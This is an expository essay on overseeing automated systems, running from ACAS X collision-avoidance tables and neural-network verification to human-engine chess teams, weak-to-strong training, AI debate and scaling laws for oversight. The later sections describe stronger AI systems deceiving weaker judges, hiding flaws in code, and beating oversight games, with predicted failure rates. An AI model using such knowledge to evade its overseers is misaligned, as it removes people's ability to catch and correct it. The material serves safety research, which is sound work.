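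### From written rules to a computed table

Large airliners now carry an older system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) describe in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. TCAS locates nearby aircraft by radio and, assuming that every aircraft flies straight on, estimates how soon each will be closest and how far away it will then be. If both the time and the distance are small, TCAS simulates a climb and a descent, each starting five seconds later to allow for the pilot's reaction. It picks the direction that gives more separation and the gentlest rate that gives enough, and the pilots hear an instruction such as "Climb, climb". If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

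Engineers added many special rules to TCAS to cope with noisy measurements and unpredictable pilots, and these rules are hard to change. In 2002 two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had told one crew to climb, but they descended on a controller's instructions, and the rules did not let TCAS reverse its advice to the other crew. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that a later version, 7.1, took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained few changes.

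For ACAS X, engineers specify a model and a set of penalties instead of writing rules about when to climb or descend. The model gives the probability of each position the aircraft may reach next, taking into account how quickly pilots might respond. The penalty is very high for a near collision and low for an alert, with extra penalties for reversing an instruction or demanding a steeper climb. A program then calculates the advice with the lowest expected penalty for every situation and stores it in a table. In 2012 this took about ten minutes on a desktop computer, and the table filled about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates the positions of the aircraft once a second and looks up the advice.

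### Two states and two actions

The method is called dynamic programming. It starts at the end and works backwards, like the program that builds a chess endgame table, but it averages over possible outcomes instead of assuming the opponent's best defence.

Suppose two aircraft are approaching each other and are either at the same height or at different heights. Being at the same height when they pass costs 100, and being at different heights costs nothing. At each step the system can stay silent, which is free, or tell the pilot to climb, which costs 10. From the same height, silence leaves a 50% chance of still being at the same height one step later, because aircraft drift, and an alert reduces that chance to 10%. Aircraft at different heights stay that way. If V_t(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s with t steps to go, then

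$$V_t(s)=\min_a\Big[c(a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t-1}(s')\Big]$$

where c(a) is the cost of action a and P is the probability that it leads to state s′.

| Steps left | Heights | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of an alert | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | same | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20 | alert |
| 1 | different | 0 | 10 | silence |
| 2 | same | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 12 | silence |
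| 2 | different | 0 | 10 | silence |

With two steps left, it is better to wait, because the danger may pass without an alert and there is still time to act if it doesn't. If the penalty for an alert were only 1, alerting at once would be better (2.1 compared with 5.5). Engineers therefore change the system's behaviour by changing the penalties, and the program works out the resulting strategy.

The real calculation has up to ten million states. When Kochenderfer and colleagues plotted a simplified version, they found a similar delay in alerting for aircraft at nearly the same height. This surprised many people who had worked for years on TCAS, which has no such delay. The researchers could explain it. An early alert might be unnecessary, or might send the aircraft the wrong way before anyone could tell which one would end up higher. The plot also showed no alerts in the last five seconds,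 because the simplified model assumed that every pilot takes exactly five seconds to react. When the researchers allowed faster reactions, the alerts extended into that period.

However, the advice is the best only for the model used to compute it. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, warn that a strategy optimised for pilots who always respond in the same way can become less safe when their responses vary. The program must also divide continuous quantities such as height into steps. According to Corteguera (2020), in *Airborne collision avoidance with three-dimensional policy*, this limits how many variables can describe an encounter and forces designers to treat horizontal and vertical movement separately.

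Because the 2012 model did not include aircraft landing side by side on parallel runways, ACAS X gave 38% more alerts than TCAS in those encounters. The developers later calculated a separate table for such approaches.

### Ten reversals in 21 seconds

Holland and colleagues describe how the team tested and revised the computed strategy over fifteen months. The team ran it and TCAS through the same simulated encounters, looked for deficiencies, changed the penalties used to compute the strategy, and calculated a new table. They went through this cycle nine times. To measure safety, they used millions of encounters generated by a statistical model of US radar data. To find needless alerts, they replayed more than 100,000 real encounters that had set off TCAS. Over 80% of these had happened during normal, safe flying.

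The team also examined hundreds of encounters individually. The first version reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter, its commands to the pilots changed direction ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The team raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further one infinite. They did not have to write a rule for that encounter or edit the table's entries by hand.

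The usual measure of safety is the risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio}=\frac{P(\text{near collision with the system})}{P(\text{near collision without it})}$$

In a near collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The ratio was 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for the ninth version of ACAS X, a reduction of 59%. Near collisions that happened only because of the system's advice fell by half. Alerts fell by at least half (the paper gives both 50% and 59%), and those that required a climb or descent fell by 28%. Instructions to climb or descend more steeply became 6% more common, because ACAS X starts with the gentlest advice that seems safe and strengthens it if necessary.

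The team measured these gains on the same encounter model and recordings that had guided the tuning, so a later European test is more independent. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) tested ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, on simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, using a model built from 12 million hours of European radar data. ACAS Xa was 16% to 24% safer than TCAS when pilots followed its advice, and about 47% safer when one pilot did not. It also issued about 60% fewer instructions.

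TCAS prevented slightly more near collisions than ACAS Xa when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system and were between 5,000 and 13,500 feet. ACAS Xa gave an instruction in 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS, though the simulations showed no harm from this. EUROCONTROL recommended approving ACAS Xa, monitoring it in service and telling pilots in training that it may give no instruction in a very close encounter.

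Simulations can miss rare failures, so researchers also tried formal methods. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014) describes how researchers worked with the ACAS X team to choose tasks that complemented the team's own checks, and built new software because existing tools were inadequate. The FAA planned the first flight test of ACAS X for August 2013, with twelve kinds of scripted encounter. More recently, AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing* reported that the company, which develops uncrewed aircraft, flew a system based on ACAS X around a Californian airport and gave the data to the committees that write the standards.

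### Standards without aircraft

Standards bodies publish the requirements and tests for ACAS X so that every manufacturer builds the same logic. EUROCAE's *ED-256 Ch. 1* announced corrections to the European standard after the first implementations exposed problems.

Manufacturers must also show that their equipment implements the standard correctly. According to *Collision Avoidance Systems*, Maggard's 2023 presentation for the FAA, the agency classes a missing or incorrect instruction as "hazardous" and a false one as "major". Developers must write the relevant software to Level B, the second-strictest of five levels in the aviation software standard. This involves tracing the code to written requirements and testing every branch. These steps show that a unit gives the advice in the table, but the evidence that the advice is good comes from the simulations and flight tests.

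The FAA published its approval standard for ACAS Xa in 2020, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) allows airliners to carry it instead of TCAS 7.1. But no airline uses it. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reported in 2026 that the FAA had yet to certify a commercial version. In AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026), a manager at the manufacturer ACSS says only entirely new types of airplane will have to carry it, so he expects it to enter service between 2035 and 2040. ACSS plans to certify ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, in 2027.

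A collision near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, has put pressure on this timetable. US accident investigators recommended installing ACAS X on all aircraft that must have TCAS. ACAS X would not have instructed the airliner's crew that night because, like TCAS, it withholds instructions below about 1,000 feet, and the aircraft collided at about 300. A prototype for helicopters might have helped, as FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reports that in a simulation it alerted the helicopter's crew 73 seconds before impact. UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026) says that lawmakers agreed in principle on 17 November to require receivers that show pilots the traffic around them. ACAS X needs these receivers, but Congress has not yet passed the law.

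### Neural networks for uncrewed aircraft

EUROCONTROL (2026) notes that systems such as ACAS Xu have to work even if an uncrewed aircraft loses contact with its pilot. ACAS Xu can advise turns as well as climbs and descents, which makes its tables much larger. An early table for turns took up more than two gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers. Kyle Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to imitate it, which reduced the storage to under three megabytes. These networks were research prototypes, and the published standard for ACAS Xu still uses tables.

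A network doesn't reproduce every entry exactly, and it also gives advice for positions between entries. Nobody can test all of these positions, because there are infinitely many. But a proof can cover them. Most units in these networks compute ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a tiny network with two such units:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

Checking three cases proves that y is never more than 1. If x is below 0, both units give 0 and y is 0. If x is between 0 and 1, only the first unit is active and y equals x. If x is above 1, y is x − (x − 1), which is 1.

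In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues applied this idea to the prototype, which had 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft would be at similar heights. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and 300 ReLU units in six layers. Each unit can be on or off, so a network has up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Reluplex uses the simplex method, a standard technique for solving systems of linear inequalities, and considers a unit's on and off states separately only when it has to.

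The researchers checked ten properties, several of them on only one network. In one of these single-network tests, they used Reluplex to prove that the network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. They also proved for 42 networks that "clear of conflict" is never the preferred advice if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

Other properties did not hold. When another aircraft is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score of the five options, but Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. When there is plenty of vertical separation and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the advice should be to continue the turn or end the alert, but one network could advise something else. Reluplex ran out of time on one property altogether, and on four of the 45 networks for another.

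Each of these proofs covers a single piece of advice, so none shows that an aircraft following the advice second by second will avoid a collision. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran tested this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022) and found situations in which the networks steered the aircraft into a collision, even assuming perfect sensors, immediate obedience and an intruder that flies in a straight line. Researchers found these failures, like the ring attack on KataGo, by searching systematically, but Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions instead of training an opponent.

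Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed a compromise in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). The aircraft would use the networks only where their advice is proven to agree with the original table, and would use the relevant parts of the table everywhere else. The proof shows that the networks match the table there, so their safety still depends on the evidence for the table.

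### How far the proofs scale

Later programs mostly calculate upper and lower limits for each unit's output and carry these through the network, instead of checking cases one by one. If the limits for the final layer rule out a violation, the proof is finished. Otherwise, the program divides the problem into parts and calculates tighter limits for each. One such program, α,β-CROWN, has repeatedly won VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification software.

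These programs can handle image networks with millions of weights, and the competition has included one with 138 million. But the properties are usually narrow. A typical proof shows that no small change to the pixels of one particular picture can alter the network's answer. If f(x) is the network's answer for picture x, the property is

$$f(x')=f(x)\quad\text{whenever}\quad |x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every pixel } i$$

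This does not cover other pictures or larger changes. Rounding can also undermine a proof. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that networks that a program had certified using exact arithmetic could give wrong answers on real computers.

Proofs about transformers are even more limited. Jason Gross and colleagues, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), proved minimum accuracies for 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Checking every input would have proved the same thing, but with much longer proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the network worked, so explanation and proof may depend on each other more as networks grow.

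No published proof guarantees the general behaviour of a large language model. The size of these models is one obstacle, and the lack of a precise property to prove is another. The collision-avoidance system has five possible outputs, such as "advise a strong right turn", so a proof can specify exactly which ones are allowed, but nobody has a formula that separates a language model's harmful answers from its harmless ones.

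### What regulators ask people to understand

Regulators compared the results of ACAS Xa with those of TCAS and did not ask for a reason behind each entry in the ACAS Xa table. EASA, the European aviation agency, judged that ACAS Xa was the only version of ACAS X shown to be equivalent to TCAS 7.1 in European airspace. This kind of comparison works when there is an accepted older system and a good record of the situations aircraft have encountered while using it.

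EASA's guidance on machine learning has to cover systems without such a predecessor. The second edition of its concept paper, published in 2024, applies to AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Developers must define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represents those conditions, test the trained model on separate data, and check it again on the hardware that will run it. The paper treats formal proofs as one possible source of evidence. It also asks for explanations that are brief and relevant to the decision at hand for pilots, and more detailed for engineers and accident investigators. In November 2025 the agency proposed turning much of this guidance into formal specifications.

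Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that enables the people overseeing them to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". Overseers must also be able to monitor the system, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists directly, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to ACAS X because aviation equipment falls under separate law, but the Commission must take the article's requirements into account in future aviation rules on AI.

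Knowing a system's capacities and limitations mostly means knowing what it will do and where it will fail. A pilot can know that ACAS Xa gives no instructions close to the ground, and that it may give no alert in some slow, close encounters, without being able to explain how the program computed the table. Engineers need to know more, because they have to decide which penalty or assumption to change when the advice is bad.

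Manheim and Homewood (2025) set a higher standard in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. They argue that people can oversee a system only if they can detect its failures, which generally requires knowing its inputs, its parts and how it reacts to change. In their view, the Act asserts that human oversight makes AI systems controllable, but it gives no evidence for this and doesn't clearly say what such oversight requires. Requiring a person to approve a decision adds little protection if that person has no real opportunity to judge it.

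Pilots have no time to repeat the calculation behind a collision-avoidance instruction, since TCAS is designed on the assumption that they start to respond within five seconds. Some pilots disregard the instructions. The Air Current cites FAA figures that 65% of pilots comply with instructions to climb and 70% with instructions to descend. Some of those who don't comply may have good reasons, such as seeing that the other aircraft is no threat, but at Überlingen disregarding the advice contributed to the collision. People exercise most of their judgement about these systems beforehand, when they set the penalties for undesirable events and examine the simulations, and afterwards, when they monitor the results.

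### The loss of overseers' skill

Even a competent overseer may not stay competent. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes away the practice people need to take over when it fails. *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from the World Economic Forum, applies this to AI. It argues that as a system improves, people hand it more work and become less able to notice its mistakes. It also says that rules can guarantee that people are able to intervene, but not that they can still tell when to do so.

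It supports this partly with flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time when automation misled them, although the correct information was in front of them. Those studies measured excessive trust, which can affect people who have lost no skill. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested skill more directly in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots' ability to read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as tracking their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. The study didn't measure the pilots' skills before they began using automation, so it can't show how much they had lost.

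There is some evidence from medicine too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found at least one growth in 22.4% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they started using AI. Changes in the patients or the workload could account for some of the difference, because the study was not randomized.

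The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without the system, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. This is sensible for the tasks Casner and colleagues studied, particularly if pilots practise keeping track of the flight as well as handling the controls. But practice can only preserve skills that people once had. No pilot could ever weigh millions of possible flight paths in five seconds, so practice can't prepare pilots to judge whether the table's advice is the best available.

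## Weaker judges overseeing stronger players

An overseer who can't tell whether a system's choice is the best available may still improve some of its choices or catch some of its mistakes. Chess players have tried this for decades in competitions that allow engines during a game.

### Two amateurs with three computers

In 2005 the chess server Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, in which players could use any help they liked. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reports that about 50 teams entered the qualifier. Grandmasters and prominent computer teams joined for the main event, in which each side had an hour per game plus 15 seconds per move. Two entrants were Hydra machines, which ran on special chess hardware with 16 and 32 processors. Both went out before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle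 tournament* (2005).

Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the tournament with three ordinary computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their US ratings as 1685 and 1398 and describes some of their opponents as 1,000 points stronger. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent would score about 0.3% of the possible points without a computer. In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov by 2½ to 1½, although he also had computers and a colleague rated above 2600.

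The winners explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They chose candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or the engines' suggestions. Each explored different lines, and then they compared how two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8, evaluated the promising ones. They had studied how each engine evaluated certain types of position, and they tried to look further ahead than the engines searched.

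In the third game of the final, nearly every engine recommended pushing a pawn on move 23. Cramton and Stephen moved their queen instead, so that Dobrov would have to misplace his own queen before he could advance his central pawns. Four moves later Fritz still rated Dobrov's position slightly better, but the amateurs won. They could overrule a much stronger program because they knew something specific about its faults.

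The tournament is weaker evidence for human judgement than its fame suggests. That game was the only decisive one in the final, and Dobrov's side was also a team of people and engines, so the victory mainly shows that some people used engines better than others. Cramton and Stephen also said they struggled in very complex positions, where they often had too little time to settle a question.

### Correspondence chess with engines

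Correspondence players have days for each move, and their international federation lets them use engines. The Correspondence Chess League of America, or CCLA, lists the results of the first 32 world championship finals. Here are some of them:

| Final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43.3% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54.4% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 74.3% |
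| 27th | 2011–2014 | 88.2% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 87.5% |

The last figure, for the 32nd final, is skewed by one competitor, who lost 13 of his 16 games. At most four of the other 120 games had a winner.

Jon Edwards won that final, and in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) he acknowledges that he was lucky. He won two games, one of them because of a clerical error. A participant in the forum discussion *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* adds that he won the other because his opponent quit the tournament.

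Only a few years earlier, Edwards had been able to win by research. In a 2017 game against the Russian correspondence champion, he played a new move that seemed to lose a piece. Engines did not show its strength when they searched only a short way ahead, but they did when he led them further down the line. He thinks that now that engines use neural networks, people's main hope is long manoeuvres in positions where the pawns are locked. In the championship he spent 37 moves forcing an opponent to advance one pawn by a single square. He could not make the next step work within the fifty-move rule, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

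Participants in the forum discussion disagree about that manoeuvre. One argues that if no superhuman engine would consider such a sequence, the engine must have a better option. Another replies that the position offered no other way to win, and that an engine can't look 30 moves ahead to find this one. The game was drawn, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

In November 2023, the next final had 55 draws and no wins, according to *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (Uski, 2023). A month later there were nine wins, apparently because one of the players, Aleksandr Dronov, had died. He had drawn six of his 16 games, according to *Alexander Dronov, 1946-2023, three-times World Correspondence Chess Champion*, which left ten unfinished. Ten players eventually shared the title. This would happen if each of them received a win against Dronov and they drew all their games with each other.

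### The claim that people became useless after AlphaZero

Carter writes that after AlphaZero, "a human partner added nothing," but he cites no games between teams and engines as evidence. The dates don't fit well either, because 88% of games were already draws in the 27th final, which ended three years before AlphaZero appeared in 2017. Edwards puts the decisive change around 2021, when neural-network engines became the standard tools for players like him.

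Some evidence suggests that people still mattered before then. Dronov won three of the finals between 2007 and 2018, all against opponents who could use engines. In the last, he won three games and lost none, although his biographer compares beating a modern engine to squeezing water from stones. Luck is unlikely to explain his repeated success, though he may have had better computers than his rivals.

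The more recent draws are harder to interpret. If chess is a draw with good play, two sides that both have a strong engine will nearly always draw, even if a person on one side finds slightly better moves. All these games also set one team against another. To measure what a person adds, a person with an engine would have to play against the same engine alone, on the same hardware and with the same time. Participants in the forum discussion propose versions of this test, such as Edwards's equipment against an unmodified engine run by a novice, but none cites a result.

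ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* takes the opposite view to Carter's and claims that AlphaZero would have struggled to win even one game against the best human-engine teams. The article promotes a database of such games, and an engine alone could also avoid defeat. The results support a more modest conclusion than either claim: by about 2022, people's contributions had become too small to win games at the highest level.

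### Training a strong model on weaker labels

Chess teams combine a person's judgement with an engine's during play. Researchers have also asked whether a weak overseer can train a stronger system. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI simulated this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small language model in place of the human overseer.

First they trained the small model on correct answers. They then had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model directly on correct answers, which gives a ceiling for its performance. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

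$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak}}$$

Suppose the weak model answers 60% of questions correctly, the strong model reaches 90% when it trains on correct answers, and a student trained on the weak model's labels reaches 75%. The student has recovered (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 50%, of the gap. A student that only matched its teacher would have recovered 0%. The measure is unstable when the gap is small. If the weak model had reached 88% and the strong model 90%, a student at 89% would also have recovered 50% of the gap, but its one-point gain could easily be noise.

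A student can beat its teacher because it has learned a great deal before it sees the teacher's labels, which only have to indicate which task to perform. But the student can also learn to reproduce the teacher's mistakes, as Burns and colleagues found when training went on too long.

### Chess puzzles and language tasks

Burns and colleagues tested the method on 22 language tasks, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. For chess, they trained the weak model on 50,000 puzzles, used it to label another 50,000 for the student, and tested on 5,000 more. Each puzzle required the models to write out the best move. Their earlier training data had included many chess games.

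Students improved on their teachers in all three areas, but by very different amounts. On language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students could recover over 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but almost nothing when the teacher was one of the smallest models. With the same teacher, larger students recovered less of the gap in chess but usually more in language. In predicting preferences, the task most like the training of real chatbots, students recovered only about 10%.

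*Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) describes the same pattern for the same three kinds of task, including OpenAI's preference task. It follows the earlier results so closely that it adds little independent confirmation.

Burns and colleagues then changed the training to make the student less obedient. If f is the student's prediction, w the weak label and f̂ the answer that the student itself thinks most likely, the new error to minimise is

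$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f,w)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f,\hat f)$$

where CE measures how far two predictions differ and α sets how far the student should trust itself. For the largest gap between teacher and student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In chess another change was more useful. The small model taught a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one in turn, and this chain produced better results than a single large step.

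Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur explained part of the effect in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). They studied models that predict a number. Let t be the true value, w the weak teacher's prediction and s the student's. Under certain conditions, the average squared errors satisfy

$$E[(s-t)^2]\;\le\;E[(w-t)^2]-E[(s-w)^2]$$

The student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the average squared disagreement between them. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The proof is related to Pythagoras's theorem and requires that some version of the student could predict the truth perfectly and that any mixture of two possible students is also a possible student. Neural networks as a whole don't meet the second condition, though it can hold if training adjusts only the last layer.

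Peter Hase and colleagues tried a different kind of weak supervision in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024). They gave language models correct labels, but only for easy questions. On hard questions, these models often improved 70% to 100% as much as models trained on hard ones. This is encouraging for overseers who can judge simple cases reliably, but people could still answer the hard questions, since the researchers needed the answers to measure success.

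More recent methods try to filter the teacher's labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) presents a way to learn when to trust the weak teacher, and claims to lose almost none of the strong model's ability. Its tests include chess puzzles, in which the model receives a list of the pieces and their squares and must name the best move. Each model's reported score is its best from three settings for generating answers, so all the scores may be slightly too high.

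None of these experiments shows that a person could train a superhuman player with labels. Burns and colleagues note that the student may find human errors easier to imitate than a small model's errors, and that today's models learn from text by people who could already do the tasks. Such text may not exist for a strategy beyond human ability, so the student might have less knowledge for the labels to bring out.

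### Debate before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed another approach in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two equally strong systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, and training rewards whichever one persuades the judge. The hope is that a false argument will have a flaw and the opponent will point it out.

Irving and colleagues compare this to a game of chess. Suppose someone claims that a position is winning, and each side has 30 possible moves at every turn. To check ten single moves ahead, a judge would have to examine 30¹⁰ lines, or about 590 trillion. In a debate, one side names its best move, the other names its best reply, and they continue in turn. The judge only has to follow ten moves and recognise who is winning at the end. If both debaters play well, the line they choose shows whether the claim is true.

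In an early experiment, the judge was an image classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It classified 59.4% of digits correctly with random pixels and 88.9% when two debaters chose them, each trying to support a different answer.

An argument in words is harder to check than a line of chess. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described "obfuscated arguments", which contain so many steps that neither debater can find the faulty one. An honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but have nothing specific to show the judge. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so it can express doubt without locating the error. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues proved that honesty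 can win under these rules, provided that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the estimates. The proof assumes idealised debaters, and real arguments may not meet the condition.

### What happened when people and models judged debates

Most experiments use questions about long stories. The debaters can read the story but the judge can't, so the debaters' advantage is more in information than in skill. The judge chooses between two answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

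In two early studies from 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues showed human judges arguments that people had written for both answers to hard questions. Each side had one turn in the first study and two in the second. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate.

Julian Michael and colleagues had more success with longer exchanges between human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can ask questions. Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

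Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges answered 60% of questions correctly without help and 88% after a debate. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Debate closed 70% of the gap to 100% for the people and 54% for the models. Accuracy also rose when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which suggests that skill helped the side with the true answer more than its opponent.

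Verified quotations probably helped the judge a great deal in this experiment. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked the quotations that really appeared in it, so the judge had a few facts that neither debater could fake. In a dispute about a chess strategy or a new network architecture, the debaters may have no such text to quote.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Weaker models again judged debates about stories, but also about mathematics, programming, logic, science and pictures. On most of these tasks, the judge could see the whole question and was only less capable than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random. But compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only with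 the stories. On the other tasks the results were mixed, and stronger debaters raised the judges' accuracy only modestly.

The comparison with consultancy can therefore make debate look better than it is. A consultant who has to defend the wrong answer half the time can mislead the judge, so debate's advantage may come as much from removing the consultant as from adding an opponent. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose which answer to defend, it usually chose the right one, and debate had a much smaller advantage. Judges were still less likely to accept a wrong answer after a debate than after a consultancy.

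In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues studied questions on which judges have strong opinions. People judged factual claims about COVID-19 after hearing from AI advisers. Debate made them about 10 percentage points more accurate than consultancy did. The gain was 15 points for people with mainstream views but only about 5 for sceptics, whose starting beliefs were more often wrong.

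Debate can also be used in training. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), Hao Lang, Fei Huang and Yongbin Li had strong models argue about each question and gave the arguments to a weak model before it wrote its labels. Student models trained on these labels did better on OpenAI's language tasks. Weak labels had already worked best on those tasks, so chess puzzles would be a harder test.

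### A player with dishonest advisers

A small trial on an internet forum put a chess player in the judge's position. In the first game of *Deception Chess*, a weak player faced the engine Komodo 12, advised by three stronger players. One adviser was honest and two wanted the player to lose. Another person assigned these roles at random, and the player did not know which adviser was honest.

One of the dishonest advisers recalled suggesting a king move that the player and both other advisers immediately called terrible. The adviser felt unable to withdraw it without arousing suspicion. So bad advice can expose an adviser even to a weak player, at least when someone stronger objects. But this was one game, and a careful deceiver would avoid moves that look bad at once. In the organisers' discussion, one participant argued against giving advisers engines, because they would then be passing on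 moves without knowing the reasons for them.

### Oversight as a contest between ratings

The experiments so far measure success at one or a few gaps in ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how success changes as the gap grows. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to get past it, and gave each player an Elo rating for that game.

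This rating depends on the player's general ability g, which also has an Elo scale. The curve is flat at first, then rises in a straight line, then becomes flat again:

$$R(g)=\begin{cases}R_{\min} & g\le a\\ R_{\min}+k\,(g-a) & a<g<b\\ R_{\max} & g\ge b\end{cases}$$

A player whose general ability is below a is too weak to do the task at all, and one above b already plays as well as the task allows. Between a and b, each extra point of general ability raises the player's rating at the task by k. The overseer and its opponent have separate curves, since finding a hidden flaw and hiding one are different skills. The usual Elo formula then converts the difference between their two ratings into the overseer's chance of success.

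Engels and colleagues checked the form of the curve on a version of Nim, a simple game in which players take objects from piles. They then fitted it to language models playing four oversight games. These included the party game Mafia, in which some players hide their identity, and a game about finding a deliberate weakness in a piece of code. They used the results to calculate how well overseers would do against systems 400 points stronger:

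| Game | Predicted success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

In an ordinary Elo contest, a player 400 points behind would win 9.1% of the time. Being the overseer therefore gives hardly any advantage in two of the four games. The overseer does far better in Debate, but succeeding in about half of cases would be poor protection against a dangerous system. The predicted success rates fall further as the systems become stronger.

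These figures apply to nested oversight, which resembles the chain of models that helped Burns and colleagues with chess. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking is easier than deceiving, so the overseer gets a 300-point bonus at each step. If it bridges a 400-point gap in one step, it has a net disadvantage of 100 points and succeeds 36% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, it has a 100-point advantage in each and a 64% chance of success, so the chance that both succeed is 0.64 × 0.64, or 41%. With four steps, each has a 76% chance, but the chance that all succeed is only 33%. Two steps work best in this example, and adding more makes failure more likely.

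This calculation assumes that failures at different steps are independent. If models of one family share a blind spot, as the superhuman Go programs did with rings of stones, a failure at one step makes failure at the next more likely. Engels and colleagues also extrapolate from models that people can already test, and the straight part of the curve may bend outside that range.

### Solutions written for a weaker checker

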